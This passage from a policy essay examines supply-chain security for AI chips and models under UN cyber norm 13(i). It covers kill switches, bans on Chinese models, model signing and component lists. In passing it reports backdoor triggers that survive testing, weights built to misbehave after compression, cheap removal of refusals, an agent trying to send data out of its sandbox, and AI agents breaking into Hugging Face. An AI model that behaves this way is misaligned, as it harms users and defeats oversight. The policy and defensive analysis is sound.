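The harm depends on the function. Reporting a chip's rough location reveals little about an ordinary commercial data centre, although the location of a military one may be secret. Disabling a chip clearly destroys its availability, which is part of the harm test in the UN's 2021 guidance. But the norm's second sentence covers functions that are both harmful and hidden, so it might not cover an openly announced kill switch. A buyer could still object under the first sentence, because users would struggle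 to have confidence in a chip that a foreign government can turn off.

The United States would therefore be responsible first for publishing what any required mechanism can do and preventing its use for other purposes. China can test imported chips or keep them out of sensitive systems. China's OEWG proposal against supplier backdoors would probably have covered remote shutdown, but the two countries would surely disagree about whether a location check that American law requires obtains data "illegally", as the proposal put it.

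A published requirement is easy to prove because the law itself is evidence, but there is no such proof that the H20 contains tracking or remote shutdown functions. China's Cyberspace Administration asked Nvidia for an explanation, but a company cannot prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function. The fear, like Western suspicion of Huawei, may be a reasonable prediction, but it does not show that the product has such a function.

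### Trackers hidden in shipments

The trackers in the Reuters report were separate devices that officials placed in selected shipments at high risk of illegal diversion to China. Some were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. Resellers had reportedly started searching for them. The report relied on anonymous sources.

Someone deliberately hid these devices from the buyers, so the first two questions are easy to answer, but the harm is less clear. A tracker that reports only its position does not read the server's data or make the server less reliable, so it barely fits the technical harm test. It was also never part of the chip. The norm's first sentence still applies, because a buyer who finds an unknown device inside a server cannot easily tell whether it is a tracker or spying equipment.

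Officials can defend a secret tracker as part of a criminal investigation, which the Global Commission's proposed norm against tampering exempts. The tracker also affects a few suspicious shipments, whereas a compulsory location check affects every honest buyer. The tracker may therefore be more proportionate, even though it fits the phrase "hidden function" much better than the location check does. A buyer could prove the tracker exists by photographing it, but would need records or an official's admission to show which government put it there.

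### The arguments over built-in controls

Supporters of the bill argue that export rules are of little use if nobody can tell where chips end up. Cotton also argued that better tracking would help sell more American technology abroad, because officials could approve exports they would otherwise refuse. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that he would install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approved. He also worried that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Both concerns have some support in the 2021 guidance.

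In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that any built-in control creates a single point of failure that attackers could exploit. It compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a similar argument against the bill, warning that location verification could create vulnerabilities in chips that American allies also use.

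This argument is convincing for remote shutdown, where a stolen key could disable thousands of machines. It is weaker for a location check that only reads data, which Nvidia now supplies. In 2025, Nvidia distinguished optional software under the user's control from a hardware backdoor. Its software will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds, though it is still not built into the hardware. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose controls that might put off Chinese customers.

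China's security argument does not depend on finding a backdoor in the H20. A government that plans to run important services on foreign chips has good reason to worry when legislators in the supplier's country discuss tracking and disabling them. Even if Nvidia is honest when it denies having a backdoor today, it cannot stop a future Congress from requiring tracking or remote shutdown.

Several analysts thought the accusation also served China's industrial policy. It came just after Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume, when Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei wanted the same customers. Chinese officials then discouraged purchases without publishing a technical finding. The timing fits the analysts' view but doesn't show that the security concern was insincere. China has also limited foreign technology in other sensitive systems, and a government can want both a secure supply and a domestic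 industry.

### Lawful access to encrypted products

Governments have long asked manufacturers to build in functions that serve the state more than the user. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government announced in 1993. Government agencies would keep copies of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could decrypt messages. The government disclosed this access function, but many users still did not want it.

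The design also failed technically. Each message carried a field that investigators needed to identify the right key, and a 16-bit checksum protected that field. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that investigators could not read through the official route. A smuggler who faked a chip's location would defeat a tracking law in much the same way, while honest customers would still have the control and its risks.

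HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compares Nvidia's opposition to kill switches with Apple's refusal to help the FBI unlock an iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would remove limits on guessing the passcode. The comparison fits the companies' main argument, that a tool built for one case endangers everyone. But access to a phone exposes private messages, while a location check reveals roughly where a machine is. A chipmaker's foreign customers also have no vote on the law that requires the check.

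A public law can still produce a hidden function. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. The law that permits such orders is public, but a company that receives one generally may not reveal it. If Congress let the Commerce Department order chip controls in the same way, foreign buyers would know that such orders were possible but not whether one covered their chips.

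## Government restrictions on foreign-made models

Governments that restrict foreign AI models have rarely pointed to a harmful function found in one, just as China published no evidence of a backdoor when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 chip. Since January 2025, these governments have cited data stored in China, Beijing's power over Chinese companies, the copying of American models and the danger of relying on a rival.

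The restrictions may still be reasonable, since norm 13(i) does not require a defence ministry to have proof of sabotage before it chooses another supplier. Keeping a model out of sensitive systems is fairly easy to justify, but a ban on everything from one country fits badly with the UN's 2021 guidance.

### The DeepSeek bans

DeepSeek released its R1 model and a chatbot app in January 2025, and governments reacted within days.

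| Government | Measure in early 2025 | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The data protection authority barred DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about personal data |
| Taiwan | A ban in government agencies and critical infrastructure | Data crossing the border and leaking |
| Australia | Removal from all federal government systems | An unacceptable security risk |
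| South Korea | Several ministries blocked the service, and the privacy regulator suspended new downloads | Weak privacy protection |
| US bodies | The Navy, NASA and states including Texas, New York and Virginia restricted official use | Security and privacy |

The Italian and South Korean regulators applied privacy laws that cover companies from any country. South Korea allowed downloads of DeepSeek again in April 2025, after the company changed its privacy policy. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, described his government's approach as country-agnostic, but Taiwan's digital ministry called DeepSeek a Chinese product.

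DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, so the storage was not a hidden function. The closest thing to a hidden function was obscured code on the website's login page, which the Canadian security company Feroot found in February 2025. The code appeared able to send information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Researchers did not see it send anything when they tested logins from North America, but they could not rule out transfers for other users.

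### American law and bills

These early measures mostly concerned the app, but in December 2025 the US Congress restricted the models themselves. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Contractors may not use these tools either, although the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

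The law firm Freshfields places section 1532 in a line of procurement bans that includes the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment. The new ban is harder to apply because a contractor has to find out who developed an AI system and who owns the developer. Its definition also includes companies on certain government lists or under foreign influence, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

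The next defence act may reach much further. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the act was still before Congress in early December. The Senate version would bar the Pentagon from models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI (Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It would also cover "derivative models", made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging a restricted model, or by training another model on its output.

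Including derivatives has some technical justification, since CrowdStrike found that a model can pick up biases from another model's answers. But the rule would presumably also exclude Arete-27B, which an American company retrained to remove Qwen's political alignment.

A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply to the whole federal government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it on 1 October 2026. Under the bill, an American company that built an accounting program on Qwen could not sell it to any federal agency. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

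Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). A separate bill would keep Chinese optical parts for data centres out of sensitive government systems (AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026)).

No federal law stops private companies in general from using Chinese models. Zhou expects a chilling effect anyway, because a company that sells to both a bank and the Pentagon may not want to maintain two versions of its product.

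### The House report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published "Beijing's AI Playbook", a 50-page report with a classified annex. Besides security, the investigation considered whether American companies had to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

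The committees began in April by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and later added the delivery company DoorDash. They requested documents, held briefings and reviewed the companies' internal evaluation records. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's foreword, they also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and held closed roundtables with officials and academics. The foreword does not list any tests of models by the committees themselves.

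The report is most useful on how American companies use these models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified it. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages of the report, those pages do not allege that any of the three companies broke the law.

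The committees' fifth finding, that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", comes closest to norm 13(i). It is right as a general claim and applies equally to American models, since experiments with planted triggers have shown that a model can pass ordinary tests and still contain a backdoor.

Some of the evidence for the finding comes from studies in which Chinese models wrote weaker code after politically sensitive prompts, though nobody has shown that anyone intended that effect. The committees also cite an assessment that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Someone could reduce its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Such attacks are a serious danger to their targets, but the model's ability to build them is not hidden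 from the person who downloads it.

The same applies to the report's example from South Korea, where an AI model worked as its user wanted. Intruders breached several large financial institutions there in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### The Huawei comparison

In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that AI models are even harder to trace because people download, alter and rename them.

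They are probably right about tracing, as the Composer 2 case shows, but removal is different. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Replacing a language model doesn't require physical work on towers, as replacing telecom equipment can. A company can make the change easier by designing its software to work with several models.

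The comparison also overlooks that Huawei could change its equipment through later updates, whereas a downloaded model stays the same unless its user changes it.

The strongest of the report's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from the riskier functions of critical infrastructure and, apart from a few waivers, from federal agencies' systems and their contractors' work. Others include an American open-weight programme and systematic testing of Chinese models (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Even if Congress rejected the bans, testing could give private buyers evidence they now lack.

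### Dependence, copying and weak safeguards

Much of the American case against Chinese models does not depend on their having backdoors or other hidden functions. A June report by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use creates dependencies that give the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, examines how open models reinforce China's industrial dominance. A government can reasonably care about both issues.

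In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies used networks of proxies to get around American developers' restrictions, probably with Beijing's awareness. If the accusation is true, the companies broke the developers' terms of use and gained an unfair advantage, but a buyer can infer little from this about whether the resulting model contains a backdoor.

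The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is worth less. This recommendation raises a question under norm 13(i) itself, because it looks rather like a government suggesting data poisoning. Companies would be deliberately spoiling data that someone plans to train on, without the customer's knowledge.

The United States can reply that the advice is public and that it protects companies against people who break their rules. This defence is reasonable if the altered answers are merely less informative. It would be much weaker if a company put security flaws into code, because the flaws could spread to customers of the copied model, and customers the company wrongly suspected would also receive them.

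Weak safeguards are a different problem from a backdoor. The US standards institute has published five evaluations of Chinese models since January 2025, according to Just Security. In one of them, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while American models refused nearly all such requests. An employer may want a model that refuses more often, but this weakness was not hidden, so the institute could measure it.

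### What changes when a model runs locally

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China. Microsoft was also offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its own cloud. This was consistent with the ban on the app, because running a copy of the weights on an American server does not send data to China.

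| Concern | DeepSeek's own app | Downloaded weights | Would it be a harmful hidden function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker receives users' data | Yes | No, unless an agent or added code sends it | Only if the maker conceals it |
| The maker changes or withdraws the model | At any time | Not the user's existing copy | A secret change could be |
| Someone trained in a trigger | Possible | Possible | Yes, if it does harm |
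| The user depends on future versions | Yes | Yes, but the old copy still works | No |
| The maker copied American models | Same | Same | No |

Some of the strongest reasons for excluding Huawei do not apply to open-weight models. China's government could order Alibaba to stop releasing models, but it could not switch off the copy that Airbnb runs. War on the Rocks notes that most users of China's open-weight models run them locally, but many others use services that send data to China.

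A model can still be unsafe after a buyer downloads its weights, because any trigger in the weights comes with the file and an agent can still try to send data out, as Qwen did in Cohere's sandbox. The buyer also has to limit what the agent can reach. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model.

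A government that bans the app but permits tested, isolated copies of the weights would keep most of the benefit and avoid the most obvious danger. The American bills treat the two alike. That is simpler to enforce, which may justify losing the benefit on a military network, but the storage of data in China is not a good enough reason to treat them alike.

### The European proposal

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the European Union identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and restrict high-risk suppliers from them. The rules would cover 18 critical sectors. Once the Union listed a supplier, mobile operators would have three years to remove that supplier's key components. The proposal named neither China nor Huawei, and it needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

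The Commission did not design the proposal around AI models, but its rules on ICT suppliers might cover a model inside a power company's software. The proposal's method is closer to the UN guidance than a list of banned companies is, because officials would have to assess a country's laws and conduct before restricting its suppliers. Huawei objected that excluding suppliers by origin, without technical evidence, would breach the Union's principles of fairness and its World Trade Organization (WTO) obligations. China threatened economic retaliation, according to a May statement from the House Select Committee on China.

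### China's own restrictions

China also excludes foreign technology. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron. The regulator said a security review had found serious problems, but did not publish the technical details. Government purchasing guidelines from the same year favour domestic processors and operating systems over Intel, AMD and Windows.

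Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms.

China restricts foreign AI models in a different way, through its content rules for public chatbots. In 2023, regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group not to provide access to ChatGPT. American developers also limit access, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

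China may also restrict foreign access to its own models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, and that the options included barring public release (CNAS (2026)). American legislators were considering limits on government procurement of Chinese models at the same time (Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*).

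### The Global Initiative on Data Security

In August 2020 the United States expanded its Clean Network programme, which urged other governments and companies to keep Chinese suppliers out of their networks. China objected to such exclusion in the Global Initiative on Data Security, which its foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced on 8 September. Wang accused "a certain country" of using security as a pretext to attack more competitive foreign companies.

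The initiative calls on states to handle data security objectively and based on evidence, to keep the global supply chain open, secure and stable, and not to obtain data located in other countries through companies without those countries' permission. It also says suppliers should not install backdoors to obtain users' data illegally, wording that China later took to the UN, and should not exploit users' dependence on their products for illegitimate gain. The commitment on dependence covers some of what the House chairmen fear from Chinese AI companies.

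China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercion. When governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025, China's foreign ministry replied that China never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. The League of Arab States signed a joint version of China's data security initiative in 2021, and five Central Asian states did so in 2022.

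The United States and its allies argue that technical evidence is not enough, because a supplier's government can later change what the supplier does. A supplier's promise not to break the law gives them little assurance, since its home government writes the law. Officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague in 2019 to discuss 5G networks. The chair's statement, known as the Prague Proposals, recommended considering the risk that a third country could influence a supplier, taking into account that country's model of governance.

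Neither China nor the United States applies its own argument consistently. China asks others for evidence but published none against Micron or Nvidia's H20 chip. The United States warns about governments that can compel companies in secret, but section 702 of its own Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it require American providers to secretly hand over foreigners' communications. A US court reviews that programme, which is a real difference from China, but the court was not set up to protect foreign users such as a German ministry.

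### Exclusion under the 2021 guidance

Excluding a foreign-made model can be a "reasonable step" under the norm. The United Nations guidance allows risk assessments to consider more than technical factors and allows for national security concerns. Governments are normally free to choose much of what they buy, and China has not joined the WTO's agreement on government procurement, so an American agency that refuses a Chinese model does not breach that agreement.

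The opposing argument is that a ban based on origin is neither objective nor impartial. It treats Qwen and DeepSeek as equally dangerous without testing either, and Alibaba cannot get Qwen off the list by improving its security. It also puts a small Chinese company with a clean record at a disadvantage to a careless American one. Under the guidance, frameworks should also be consistent with a state's international obligations, which may include trade rules when a ban extends beyond government purchases.

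Origin can be objectively relevant, however. If someone finds a trigger in an American model, US investigators can demand the training records and question the staff. They would need China's help to do the same with a developer in Hangzhou. For the same reason, a Chinese ministry has good reason to prefer a Chinese model. A risk assessment can therefore fairly consider origin, but a rule based only on origin does not amount to a risk assessment.

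A useful test of a restriction is whether the government imposing it would accept the same rule from another country. Australia could probably accept a rule that removed apps from official devices if they posed an unacceptable risk. The China FIREWALL Act would, roughly, bar federal purchases of any product containing a Chinese model, and the United States would be unlikely to accept an equivalent European law against American models. China's reported rule for state-funded data centres does worse because it excludes all foreign AI chips, including those from countries with which China has no dispute.

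The experts also encouraged states to publish the "evidence base and data supporting decisions" on ICT security. This voluntary confidence-building measure is separate from norm 13(i), but it would make exclusions easier to judge. A government could publish its criteria and test results, keep genuine secrets in an annex, and review the decision when a supplier fixes a problem. The House report partly does this in its 50 public pages, while the regulator published only an announcement on Micron.

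### The costs of banning and not banning

The best argument for a broad ban is that testing cannot prove a model safe. Scanners miss some backdoor triggers, and a government that waits for proof may find it only after a theft. A defence ministry loses little by avoiding the risk if an alternative is available at a reasonable price. Checking every new version of every Chinese model would also take up scarce specialists' time.

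The argument weakens as the ban widens. A school district that summarises public meetings with Qwen has few secrets to lose, and the price difference may matter to it. The committees also say that American open-weight models were less competitive, citing a ranking in which the best one came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

Excluding foreign models can also harm security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models. Hall reports that the models' safety restrictions blocked some of this work, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. A strict ban would have denied the defenders a tool that the next attacker could still download. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts for a similar reason that American restrictions can stop capable models from spreading.

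A ban may also encourage companies to hide which models they use. Anysphere's customers did not learn about the Moonshot model from Anysphere, and a company that could lose federal contracts would have even more reason not to disclose such a model. Penalties for false statements would deter some companies, but only if someone could determine which model a product used.

### The Anthropic designation

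In March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk, a label associated mainly with foreign suppliers such as Huawei. The department had wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

One of the laws the department used defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert a system. The definition is close to the idea of a harmful hidden function, but Anthropic's two restrictions were not malicious, and the company had stated them openly in a contract dispute. The department could also have bought another model.

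The government's better argument, made in court, was that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation if it believed the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once the model was running on the military's classified systems. Buyers have good reason to worry that a supplier could control a model remotely, wherever the supplier is based. But that worry justifies a technical check of who can change the model, and it would apply less to downloaded Chinese weights than to many American services.

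Courts disagreed in their first rulings. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation and found that it was probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different procurement law while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

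The dispute did not involve norm 13(i), since no other state was a party, but it helps China's argument that governments stretch supply chain security to cover other disagreements. If Washington can call an American company a "supply chain risk" over the terms of a contract, Alibaba can reasonably ask for a more precise accusation before another government removes its models.

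## Signing, component lists and certification for AI products

A government that does not want to ban foreign models can ask suppliers to show where a product came from and that nobody altered it on the way. Tools for this now include digital signatures on models, lists of a product's components and a European law on software security. They fit the "reasonable steps" in norm 13(i) fairly well.

Signing, component lists and certification are good ways to reveal a swapped file or an undeclared supplier. They do not show that a model has no backdoor, and nobody can currently certify that.

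### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process with four main steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a fingerprint of every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration files. Changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different fingerprint.
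2. The software lists the fingerprints and signs the list with a private key that only the publisher holds.
3. The publisher releases the signature alongside the model.
4. The user's software recalculates the fingerprints from the downloaded files, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

If an intruder breaks into a model hub and replaces a medical model with a copy that leaks patients' records, the new file's fingerprint will not match the one on the developer's signed list, and the check will fail. The intruder can write a new list but cannot sign it as the original developer. A hospital can run this check on an ordinary computer without knowing how the model works.

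Signatures would have been useful after the Hugging Face breach, when the company could say only that it had found no evidence of tampering with users' models. If the publishers had signed those models, anyone could have checked them for tampering without relying on the company's records.

The hospital's check would still pass if the developer's staff had planted the leak before signing, because the hospital would receive exactly what the developer released. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, notes that the SolarWinds malware went undetected for months partly because it carried a valid digital certificate. Pearcy's company, HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, recommends scanning models as well as signing them, but scanners also miss some backdoors.

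A signature also proves only that someone had the key. The impostor who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed the fake model under another name, and a user who didn't check the name would have seen a valid signature. Attackers who take over a publisher's automated release system may also be able to sign files with it. Sigstore, a free signing service, is a partial remedy. It records signatures in a public log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, and a publisher that watches the log can notice a signature it did not make.

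Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Nvidia instructs users to download the public certificate from the catalogue's servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so a cautious ministry should get the certificate some other way.

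### Compressed copies

Many people run a compressed copy of a model instead of the files the developer signed. The copy, often made by a stranger, stores each weight in about four bits instead of 16. The developer's signature does not cover this copy. The stranger can sign it, but a dishonest one could also sign a backdoored copy.

The obvious way to check a compressed model is to compress the original again and see whether the result is identical. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion exactly. Compression involves a lot of rounding, and the same program can round differently depending on how it was built, so two honest people can compress the same model and get files with different fingerprints.

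Better records would solve much of this problem. In a trial with four Qwen repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two details the publishers had omitted, then reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit. They also found a software setting that gave identical results on every type of machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

An exact match would show that the person who compressed the model did so honestly, but not that the original was safe. An attacker can design weights that misbehave only after they are compressed, even if the compression is honest.

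### Component lists

A component list, or software bill of materials, is mainly useful after something goes wrong. When researchers found the Log4j flaw in 2021, many companies did not know which of their products contained Log4j. A list for an AI product would help a hospital find out whether its chatbot uses a base model in which someone has discovered a trigger.

CISA argued in 2023 that such lists should include AI models and their data, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) recalls. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the most detailed official template so far. It divides the information into seven groups, and these entries matter most for hidden functions:

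| Part of the product | What the list should record |
|---|---|
| Model | Its producer, its fingerprint, and any earlier model it came from |
| Data | Where each dataset came from, how someone collected and processed it, and its fingerprint |
| Software | The libraries, frameworks and firmware the system needs |
| Hardware | A link to a separate hardware list, if one exists |
| Security | Protective measures, known vulnerabilities and any certifications |

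Had Anysphere published such a list for Composer 2, its customers would have known from the start that the model came from Moonshot AI.

The G7 agencies state that their template is not mandatory and that a component list is not enough to secure a supply chain. Suppliers write their own lists, and a supplier that had planted a trigger would be unlikely to declare it. But a false entry about a base model or dataset gives investigators a specific claim to disprove, unlike a vague promise of security.

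Most public models are far from meeting the template. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to build lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. About 73% of the lists included a licence, 39% named at least one dataset and 10% included a safety assessment.

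Those figures are only a rough guide. Every list got full marks for basic fields such as a serial number, which raises the average. But the tool found no statement of intended use for any of the models, probably because it failed to extract them, since many developers do publish one. A field also counts towards the score even if the developer has filled it in with something false.

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain advised organisations to track where AI data comes from and to use digital signatures to detect changes. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* reports that separate international guidance from October 2025, updated in March 2026, warned of supply chain risks from ready-made models and third-party datasets. In July 2026, CISA and partners including India and South Korea updated the minimum contents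 for all software component lists, including those for AI software (CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026)).

### What a new name hides

When one company fine-tunes another's model and renames it, a buyer may know only about the second company. Cisco and the AI company VAIL studied this in August 2026, using Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own weights.

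Model names are a poor guide to which base model was used. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 Nemotron models built on Qwen, only one of which has "Qwen" in its name. All nine of the Llama-based models have "Llama" in theirs, as Meta's licence for recent Llama models requires. This suggests that a simple licence condition can preserve information that fine-tuners would otherwise drop.

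The researchers then tested whether the ancestry was still detectable. Cisco's method compared the models' weights, while VAIL's compared their responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

| Origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
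|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods ranked the three groups correctly. Fine-tuning and renaming had hidden the models' Qwen ancestry from a casual buyer but had not erased it.

Individual models varied widely around these averages, however. Measured by behaviour, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for Qwen-based models and from 1% to 38% for models built on Nvidia's own weights, so an investigator could not reliably use this number to tell which group a single unknown model belonged to. Models can also resemble each other because they share training data, and Nvidia has used Qwen to generate some of its data. Chang and colleagues therefore treat similarity as a reason to investigate and not as proof of descent. Nvidia had also disclosed the ancestry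 itself, so the study did not test a company trying to hide it.

Cisco has released its tool as open source. It can compare two models or search for a model's likely ancestors among about 150 base models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

The findings complicate bans based on origin. Cisco warns that a country label can miss a model from a permitted country that is derived directly from restricted weights. The Senate's proposed defence act addresses this by covering derivatives of Alibaba's models, so it would presumably exclude more than two dozen models from Nvidia, an American company. To enforce such a rule, the Pentagon would need suppliers to list components honestly, or much better lineage tests.

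### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone furthest in turning good practice into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including secure design, regular testing and support that normally lasts at least five years (Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)). Manufacturers must also list a product's components, including at least its main dependencies, but they need not publish the list.

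The European Commission issued guidance on the Act in July 2026. It is not binding and does not settle how the law applies to AI models, but its general rules suggest the following:

| Product | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A paid program that runs a model on the customer's computer | Covered |
| A chatbot that people use only through a website | Usually not covered |
| A remote model that an installed program needs in order to work | Covered if the program's maker is responsible for developing it |
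| A model that a hobbyist gives away | Not covered |
| A free model that a company uses to make money from other products | Possibly covered |

The Act is also difficult to apply to open-weight models. It defines software as computer code, and weights are not code in the usual sense. Its lighter rules for open-source software also require "openly shared" source code, but many developers release weights without the code or data behind them. The Commission has said it may publish guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act, which could clear some of this up.

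For now, the Act most clearly affects companies that build models into their products. A German firm that sells an accounting program based on Qwen must carefully choose and check its components, even if Alibaba has no duties for the free model. A firm that substantially changes a product and sells the result becomes its manufacturer under the Act, and extensive fine-tuning might count as such a change.

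The Act's requirements would not necessarily uncover a backdoor's trigger. A manufacturer must not sell a product with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, but it either doesn't know about a well-made backdoor or won't admit to it.

### Comparison with the 2021 guidance

| Measure | Suggestion in the UN guidance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model signing | Good practices by suppliers, and common standards that work across borders (paragraph 57) | Backdoors added before signing |
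| Component lists | The same, and more choice for buyers (paragraph 57) | Missing or false entries |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendors build in security throughout a product's life (paragraph 58) | Many hosted services and free models |
| Certification | "Independent and impartial" certification (paragraph 58) | No reliable test for hidden triggers |

The European law is also more impartial than a ban on Chinese models, because Alibaba and a French competitor face the same requirements and either can meet them. It fits the guidance's aim of equal footing less well, because compliance is harder for small companies.

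None of the first three measures restrains a government's own spies. A state could require signatures and component lists from every supplier while secretly asking one of them for a backdoor.

### Whether anyone can certify a model

A laboratory can certify that a file has a particular fingerprint and passed certain tests on a given day. Auditors can already certify a developer's procedures under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but neither kind of certificate rules out a hidden trigger in the model.

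Existing law does not fill the gap. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of most products may assess their own compliance, while stricter procedures apply to certain "important" and "critical" products. The important products include browsers, password managers and smart-home assistants, but no category covers language models in general.

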